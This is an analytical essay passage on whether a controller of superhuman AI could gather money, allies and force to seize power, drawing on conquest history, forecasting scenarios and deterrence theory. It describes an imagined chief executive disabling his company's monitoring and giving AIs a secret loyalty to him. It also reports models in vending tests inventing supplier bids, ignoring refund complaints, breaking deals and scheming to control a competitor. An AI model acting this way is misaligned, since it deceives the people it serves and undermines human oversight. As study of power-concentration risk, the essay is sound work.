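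Neither side of the debate pays enough attention to the possibility of a president and an AI company working together. In the table, the president has the soldiers and legal authority that the company lacks, and the company has the AI that he must buy. Both must buy most of their robots, but the president can use the defence budget. Only a few people would need to agree, and their dealings could look like ordinary procurement. The two sides would still have reason to distrust each other, because the president could have the chief executive arrested, and the chief executive could supply him with machines that have a secret loyalty to someone else.

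## Whether superhuman AI could win its controller money and allies

A president and the head of an AI company could help each other take power because each has what the other lacks. According to the bootstrapping claim, the company head wouldn't need the president. In its strongest form, the claim is that someone with obedient superhuman AI, computers to run it and little else could use the AI to get money, allies, hardware and eventually a force that makes people obey. If so, starting without these assets would only delay him.

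### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists the six "superpowers" he thought an AI might use to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use some of these to gain others. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary human social skills could get researchers to help improve it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book, gives its conclusion that a superintelligent AI could bring "any resources on earth" under its control.

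Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. It follows almost automatically that an AI with a superpower at earning would not be short of money for long, since it could out-earn everyone else put together. It is harder to say whether anyone's AI would get that far ahead while other people had good AI too.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He asks whether a superhuman AI might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. A commenter adds that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but had few of our abilities because they lacked our accumulated knowledge. This objection is weaker against an AI that has already read much of what people have written, but the AI would still need the factories and organisations that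 put this knowledge to use.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, made a different argument in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed AI only about as capable as people, but in very large numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and he calculated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He argued that the copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million of them could do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, except when waiting for something in the physical world.

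Karnofsky was describing AI systems that act for themselves, and his argument is weaker for AI that a person controls. He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single actor could overpower the rest. He replies that this won't help if AIs everywhere coordinate against people. But if a human controller's AI obeys him, his rivals' AIs presumably obey them, and that balance of power could keep him from overpowering them.

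A human controller also has advantages over an AI acting alone. He can own property, sign contracts and rent computers in his own name, while a rogue AI would have to hide or find people to act for it. On the other hand, the police can arrest him.

### Selling AI labour, trading and invention

The most obvious way to make money from superhuman AI is to sell its work. Suppose a human expert costs $100 an hour, and an AI that does the same work at the same speed costs $1 an hour to run. A company with the only such AI could charge $90 an hour and keep $89. If a rival had an equally good AI, competition would push the price towards $1. If the rival's AI also cost $1 an hour but took 50% longer on each job, the leader could charge at most about $1.50 and keep 50 cents. The profit therefore depends on how much better the company's AI is than the next-best AI, even if both are far better than people.

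A shortage of computers would keep prices higher, because AI companies couldn't serve every customer. Chip makers and cloud providers could then demand much of the profit. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* suggests that the leading company might escape this competition by buying all the new chips. Better AI would bring in more revenue, which would pay for more chips and so lead to still better AI. If an hour on a chip earns $3 with the leader's model and $2 with a rival's, the leader can outbid the rival by paying $2.01, but two-thirds of its earnings then go to the chip's seller. The seller also has reason to keep the rival in business, because a sole remaining customer could dictate prices.

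Trading is faster, but only so much money can be invested profitably in one strategy. Between 1988 and 2018 the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66% a year before fees. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $159 billion in ten years. But Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion by returning profits to its investors, because much larger trades would have moved prices against it.

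Exchanges can also block a trader's gains by halting trading or cancelling trades. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars, and another answered that the world would close its stock markets first. On a smaller scale, the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades in March 2022 after the price more than doubled within hours, and English courts upheld the decision.

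Inventions could be worth far more, but inventors usually keep little of that value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value they had created since 1948. At that rate, a company would have to create about $45 trillion of value to earn $1 trillion.

A firm that controls superhuman AI might do better by keeping the AI's inventions to itself. *Fund UberTool?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, considers an imaginary firm that uses its tools to make better tools and sells almost none of them. Hanson objects that bursts of progress in which tools improve one another usually end quickly. He counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. AI that improves AI may be more likely than most tools to cause another, but the rarity of such cases is a good reason not to assume that one firm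 will do it alone.

Even with these limits, money is probably the easiest missing asset for superhuman AI to supply. A controller doesn't need to own most of the world economy, and a lead of a few months might bring in tens of billions of dollars. But nobody could lawfully sell him an army, just as nobody can lawfully sell one to a rich company now.

### Experiments with AI-run businesses

Current AI can run a small business, but not very well. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, stocking a small refrigerator and setting prices. The first model used, Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

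Claudius rarely had a loss-making week once it ran on later models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5), had better software and was required to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such deals. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the business's chief executive. People still had to deliver the goods and fill the shelves.

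The Wall Street Journal's reporters were more difficult customers. According to Futurism, the AI running a kiosk in their newsroom bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. All these trials involved tiny sums. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by Andon Labs, which set up the machines, gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven of them.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which an AI manages a vending machine business for a year. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the average final balance across five runs. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. A few months later Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 against competing AI-run machines, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.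 Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, though that figure isn't for the competitive version.

The models have often earned their money dishonestly. Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and made less money. In a run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices, a very small example of an AI trying to turn a business advantage into control over someone else.

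In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but got their schedules wrong and ordered too much stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty windows, many candles and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Early revenue was only $2,000, according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*. Andon Labs has since opened other AI-run shops and cafés, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI at one café interviewed barista applicants by phone and offered one the job.

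These experiments are weak evidence about superhuman AI, which by definition would be much harder to fool. They suggest that an AI would have little trouble hiring people for ordinary work, since even one that chose its stock badly was able to hire them, but recruiting people to help overthrow a government is much harder.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that small forces have sometimes gained control of huge territories with only modest advantages. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand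 European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He argues that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Europeans had done this sort of thing before and their opponents had not. They found local enemies of the ruling power and knew which promises they could break. An AI might therefore need only to be somewhat better than its opponents at planning and persuasion. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge.

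Several readers replied that disease was a large part of why these conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and fled the capital, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that it played no part in Albuquerque's success. He accepts that it may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies afterwards. His answer is good for Mexico but weaker for Peru, where smallpox and civil war had badly weakened the Incas before Pizarro arrived.

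The advantage in weapons may also have been larger than he allows. Devereaux, the historian who compared Walmart with states, thinks horses, steel or disciplined infantry might each have given an Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. If Devereaux is right, the American cases are better evidence about superhuman AI than about AI with a modest lead.

The huge native armies support Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but the native allies may also have been using the Spaniards. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that these allies did much of the fighting and had their own reasons for it. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were old enemies of the Aztecs, and the Spaniards were useful to them as auxiliaries.

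Kokotajlo says the conquerors succeeded more or less without support from home. Cortés had defied his superiors and had to defeat a force sent to arrest him. But he then recruited the survivors, which gave him reinforcements from Spain's empire without its permission. Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to represent a powerful state probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, and that Albuquerque had more help from home. An AI company that rebelled against its own government would not have the backing of such a state.

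There were also serious failures, though he denies choosing only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600 and lost about half of them without conquering anything. The winners didn't rule for long. The Spanish king soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro, and Albuquerque lost his post to rivals at court. Their small forces won territory for Spain and Portugal, which had the officials and ships to keep it.

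### A chief executive who takes power quietly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, describes how a company head might gain control without an open fight. In its story, in 2027 the head of the fictional company OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses requests and keeps no record of them. He tells a few employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he needs to turn off the company's monitoring. Copies of the model then give OpenBrain's AIs a secret loyalty to him, which those AIs pass on to their successors.

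A government committee later takes over many of his powers, but the AI it relies on is secretly his. The AI helps persuade the president to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain his rivals' computers. It writes better speeches for him than for anyone else and quietly promotes good news about him on social media. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him an adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people, leaving the president with the title but no real power.

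The story depends on four assumptions:

- developers can give AI the goals they want;
- nobody can reliably check what those goals are;
- one company and one country have a commanding lead;
- the company's head wants to take over.

The group admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals can't easily know whether they are set correctly. OpenBrain's chief executive has the same problem, because an AI that was using him would look the same as one that served him until it turned on him. The third assumption doesn't hold in late 2026, when several companies have models of similar strength. In the story, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead.

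Members of the group disagree widely about the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Their personal guesses differ by a factor of ten, from 2% to 20%.

One commenter doubted that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of success by more than ten. If the chief executive began with one chance in 1,000, a tenfold increase would raise it to only about 1%. The commenter said TikTok could have promoted a candidate friendly to China, but probably couldn't have put one in power without people noticing. The story's author replied that the AI would coordinate its influence over every important person at once, and that the chief executive already had power and prestige. The commenter then accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics, but remained unsure that AI would reach that level so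 soon.

Another commenter said that researchers have evidence of AI shifting the views of large groups, but no evidence of AI getting a particular person to do a particular thing. That fits the persuasion experiments, where AI changed average opinions and collected signatures, but the scenario requires an AI that can reliably influence a few advisers and a president.

It is also a poor example of gaining power from almost nothing, because the chief executive starts with the world's leading AI company and gets much of what he lacks from the state. The president gives him computers and an official post, and the army buys weapons in which his AI has hidden flaws. Like Crassus and the East India Company, he gets his power from a government, but this government doesn't know how much power it has given him.

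### Promises to people who will soon be replaceable

Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit people by promising to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. A sensible person would ask why the AIs would keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to help explain why a declining state may attack a rising one. The rising state can promise to be moderate, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

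This problem would be extreme for a controller of superhuman AI, because the machines his allies help him build could replace them. Suppose a general's post is worth 1 unit a year to him, and he expects to keep it for 20 years. The controller offers him 5 units a year to join a coup. If the general expects machines to replace him after three years, ending the payments, the offer is worth 15 units, less than the 20 he would give up. He would need at least 6.7 units a year, and more to cover the risk that the coup fails. If machines could replace him after one year, he would need at least 20. Better AI could replace him sooner, so he should ask for more. He could ask for the money in advance, but a ruler who controls everything could take it back.

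The same calculation can also favour the controller. If the general expects the lawful government to replace him with machines in three years, his present post is worth only 3, and an offer worth 15 looks generous. Officers who think they will soon be useless may be easier to recruit than those who feel secure in their jobs.

History suggests that allies are safe while they are useful. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke treaties with their native allies. Tlaxcala, one of those allies, nevertheless kept its own council and some privileges for generations, partly because Spain still needed its soldiers and settlers. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that a dictator's promise to share power is credible only while his allies can threaten to remove him. Allies could no longer make that threat against a dictator with an obedient robot army.

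AI might make some promises easier to believe. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even if they meet only once. Each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise don't." A player who rewrites his program to cheat loses the other's cooperation, because the two programs no longer match. But nobody can read a large AI model this way, so the general would have to trust that the model had no secret loyalty to the controller.

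The machines could instead act only on orders from both the controller and the general, which would give the general a veto. The veto would also have to cover retraining, repairs and new machines, or the controller could build a second army that obeyed only him. A controller who agreed to all this would be sharing power, and might see little benefit in having given up his lawful business.

A potential ally would have little reason to trust current models. In a simulation of competing vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff without asking them to approve each deal, but colleagues trading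 possessions need far weaker guarantees than conspirators do. A model trained to keep its word might be a better partner, though the ally would still depend on the model owner's next instructions. Superhuman persuasion could make the problem worse, because anyone who knew how persuasive the AI was would have good reason not to believe it.

People who don't know what they are helping with don't need such guarantees. An electrician wiring a robot factory wants to be paid on time and has no reason to ask who will rule the country afterwards. A controller could get a lot of help this way, and AI could divide the work so that few people saw its purpose. This wouldn't work with the commander of a battalion near the capital, who would know what he was being asked to do.

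## Whether missing assets could be gathered before others react

An electrician may never ask who will own the robots he helps to make, but a tax inspector, a rival company or a foreign spy might. Someone who starts with superhuman AI and little else has to collect the other assets before one of these people stops him. His attempt succeeds only if

*A* < *D* + *R*,

where *A* is the time he needs to assemble the assets, *D* is the time before somebody able to stop him notices, and *R* is the time that person or government then takes to do it.

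Suppose the head of an AI company needs 18 months to get enough robots, weapons and allies. The government finds out in month 6 and takes four months to act, so it stops him in month 10, eight months before he would be ready.

| Change to the example | Assembly (months) | Discovery plus response (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 + 4 = 10 | He fails |
| Better AI halves assembly time | 9 | 6 + 4 = 10 | He succeeds |
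| Nobody notices until month 15 | 18 | 15 + 4 = 19 | He succeeds |
| Court cases delay the response by nine months | 18 | 6 + 13 = 19 | He succeeds |
| Assembly, discovery and response all change moderately | 12 | 8 + 5 = 13 | He succeeds |

These changes can work against each other. If he halves assembly time by placing larger orders, the government may notice in month 4 instead of month 6. It would then stop him in month 8, a month before he finished.

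The actor also has to finish before anyone can stop him. If the police, a regulator, a rival company and a foreign state each had a 30% chance of stopping him, independently of the others, his chance of getting past all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. His real chance would probably be higher, because all four may rely on the same few warnings and so miss him together.

### What thinking alone can't speed up

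AI shortens the parts of the work that consist of thinking. Suppose an actor needs 18 months to gather the assets he lacks, and the government would stop him in month 10. If research, design and planning take up 12 of those months, and construction, testing and deliveries take up six, AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the 12 months to less than four days. He would then finish in just over six months, before the government stopped him. But if thinking takes up only six of the 18 months, the same AI would leave him with just over 12 months of work, and the government would stop him before he finished.

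In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two AI projects that learned from practice. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. A robot that searches houses is much more like a self-driving car than a chess program.

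A secret project could ignore safety rules and accept more accidents, but it would still have to wait for test results. It also couldn't test some things at all. For example, it couldn't stage repeated trial coups to find out which officers would join.

Permits and official procedures add delays that have little to do with how fast anyone thinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

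A rich company can sometimes avoid these delays. By its own account, xAI took 122 days in 2024 to build the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines there before it had a permit for them. But xAI could buy 100,000 finished chips from Nvidia, while a company that had to build its own chip factory first would need years.

### What outsiders can see

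Colossus was also hard to hide. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site, and a thermal camera found that 33 were hot. The company had applied for a permit for 15. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 such chips use roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and somebody has to supply that electricity or the fuel to generate it.

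States struggle to hide large construction projects too. In 2021 two American researchers found about 120 missile silos in commercial satellite pictures, which China was building in the desert near Yumen. Factories also need suppliers, who keep records. Employees may talk, and a California law that took effect in 2026 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks.

Preparations made with software leave fewer signs than physical ones. A company that switches computers from serving customers to making plans for its chief executive may use no more electricity than before, and it can run a million more copies of a model without hiring anyone. Photographs can't show outsiders whether a model is secretly loyal to someone, and outsiders may not know how capable an unreleased model is.

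A model's effects can still become visible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI was finding flaws on a large scale. But Anthropic had announced in April that the model could do this, when its partners were already using it, so outsiders learned of the ability mainly because the company chose to tell them.

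A sudden stop in publication can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

Detecting a project is easier than working out its purpose. A satellite can show the size of a robot factory but not whom the robots will obey. If officials in the example noticed the factories in month 6 but didn't understand their purpose until month 15, they would react too late.

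### How quickly others could stop it

Police can arrest a company's chief executive within hours of getting a warrant, but arresting a head of state can take much longer. Investigators tried to arrest President Yoon of South Korea on 3 January 2025, a month after he declared martial law, but his guards and some soldiers blocked them. Police returned with many more officers and arrested him on 15 January.

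A court order or an official seizure might take days or weeks. New legislation is usually too slow. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it didn't enter into force until August 2024. Governments therefore need to have most of the necessary powers before they discover a threat.

Acting faster isn't always better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy took six days to announce a blockade after learning about the Soviet missiles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes his brother Robert, who believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. The crisis also shows that completing preparations doesn't guarantee success. Soviet crews had many of the missiles ready to fire before the crisis ended, but Moscow withdrew them anyway.

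A foreign government might act when the domestic one can't or won't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance through AI. They reason that if the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. For example, its AI might find every nuclear submarine, or design defences that stop every missile. A threatened state could disrupt the AI's training with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centres.

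Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists between the leading AI powers because sabotage is relatively easy. They also think it could discourage anyone from trying to dominate. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

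Some historical evidence supports the idea that states will sabotage a dangerous project in time. Israel obtained photographs from inside a secret Syrian nuclear reactor in early 2007 and bombed it that September, before it began operating. But discovery didn't stop North Korea's program. The United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but held back, partly because it feared a war that could devastate Seoul. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

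The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because its submarines and missiles survive, but it has to detect and sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms that required no unusual data centre, or could mistake harmless work for a breakthrough and attack it.

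Sabotage may also only delay a project, because its owner can keep copies of the model elsewhere and rent other computers. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China is less believable because it would mean attacking a nuclear power. A rival might not care who rules a foreign country as long as the new ruler didn't threaten it. A plotter who wanted to control only his own country might therefore have less to fear from foreign sabotage than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

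The threat of sabotage could even help a plotter at home. A government that feared foreign attacks on its data centres might hide them, which would make it harder for its own legislators and journalists to see what it was doing there. The openness that the three authors recommend would reduce this danger, but a government in a tense race may not accept it.

### How long AI leads last

An actor's rivals are most dangerous if they have AI as good as his. Epoch AI measures how long each leading model stays ahead, using an index that combines results from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. If the same pace continued through the 18 months in the example, the lead would change hands about 11 times.

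These figures probably exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. Epoch counts any increase in the best score as a change of leader, even if the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful, and a model's lead also ends when its own developer releases a better one. The figures may also understate how far ahead the leader is, because they count only from a model's release. If a company used a model privately for four months before releasing it, the index would leave out those four months.

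Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so these models limit how far one company can get ahead of everyone else. Epoch's scores suggest that the best open-weight models were roughly five to seven months behind the leading models in the first half of 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025. Two open-weight models from Chinese companies later scored slightly lower, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 151.4 in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 152.7 in June. The margins of error are several points wide, so these gaps are approximate.

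A government with an open model might be able to analyse suspicious purchases or check for cyberattacks even if the leading company refused to help. But a model that is half a year behind may not be good enough, and running many copies still takes a lot of chips.

### Whether automated research could lengthen a lead

A small lead could become much more valuable if AI took over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of AI thinking grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Research should speed up sharply once AI does as much thinking as people do, and the first company to automate its own research would benefit first.

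Suppose a company is seven weeks ahead of its rival when it automates its research, and automation makes its progress ten times faster. Over the next seven weeks it makes 70 weeks of ordinary progress, more than the 14 months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 Pro. The rival then automates too and moves at the same speed, so it stays seven weeks behind, but its AI now trails by 70 weeks of ordinary progress.

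Automation can widen the gap in capability without giving the leader more time. To gain time, the leader would have to slow its rival down, for instance by buying the chips the rival needs. A seven-week lead might be enough to break into computer systems or manipulate a few officials, but it is very little time to build a robot army. A leak, a theft or a departing researcher could shorten the lead further.

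By 2026 there was some evidence that AI was speeding up research. Amodei wrote in January that AI-written code was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. He thought AI might be as little as one to two years away from building its successor by itself. He knows the work well, but his company sells AI that writes code.

Independent measurements are less clear. METR, a research group that tests AI, reported in July 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026 METR said that newer tools probably did save time, but it couldn't measure how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without them.

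Whether Epoch's index shows acceleration depends on the start and end dates chosen. The best score rose by 3.4 points between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, then by 10.8 points in the next six and a half months. But no model beat GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, during the following two months. A faster rise in scores could also come from more computing power rather than from automated research.

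Leads were still short in June 2026, so there was no sign that automation had let one company pull far ahead of its rivals. Research could still have sped up, because several companies had similar tools and could all have been moving faster together.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automation will bring a sudden change. They note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but think more papers may not mean more progress. A study of over a billion citations found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that AI was nowhere close to repeatedly improving itself. That judgement predates the systems of 2026. They also conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself repeatedly.

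### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power, for example by limiting each system's access, auditing it and making it stop automatically when something goes wrong. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even capable systems can have real power only if people and institutions make certain choices.

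Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing AI that might escape human control. The head of a company with obedient AI can make some of those choices himself, but not for the army or the central bank, so Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still applies outside his company.

They also expect that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments in which AI beat elite debaters don't disprove this, because people have little to lose by changing an opinion or giving away part of a £1 bonus, whereas an officer who joins a coup could be killed.

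Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which matters enormously for anyone trying to control a country. They also accept that a single company could become so powerful that its mistakes would endanger everyone, and they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accidents.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to forecast elections, so there is no reason to think people are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities come mostly from their tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. This answer works well when everyone has similar AI but badly when one actor's AI is far better than anything his opponents can use, so its strength depends on how long leads last.

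Other critics accept that AI will spread slowly but think the comparison with earlier technologies is incomplete. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adopt AI slowly but thinks they understate its impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people could work with their brains when machines replaced muscles, and asks what they will do when machines replace brains too. A response published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely discusses the danger of doing things faster and in greater volume than ever before. That speed and volume could help a would-be ruler gather missing assets much faster.

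Slow adoption of AI and robots hinders both a plotter and the people trying to stop him. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to reorganise around it. A plotter has fewer machines to take over if the army takes years to adopt robots, but police and intelligence agencies that are slow to adopt AI may notice him later and respond more slowly. He only has to reorganise his own company.

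Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar gap between what AI can do and society's ability to understand and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but they add that this doesn't prove control has failed, because existing safeguards may have room to spare. In the example, the government had eight months to spare, so it could have taken twice as long to act and still stopped him in month 14.
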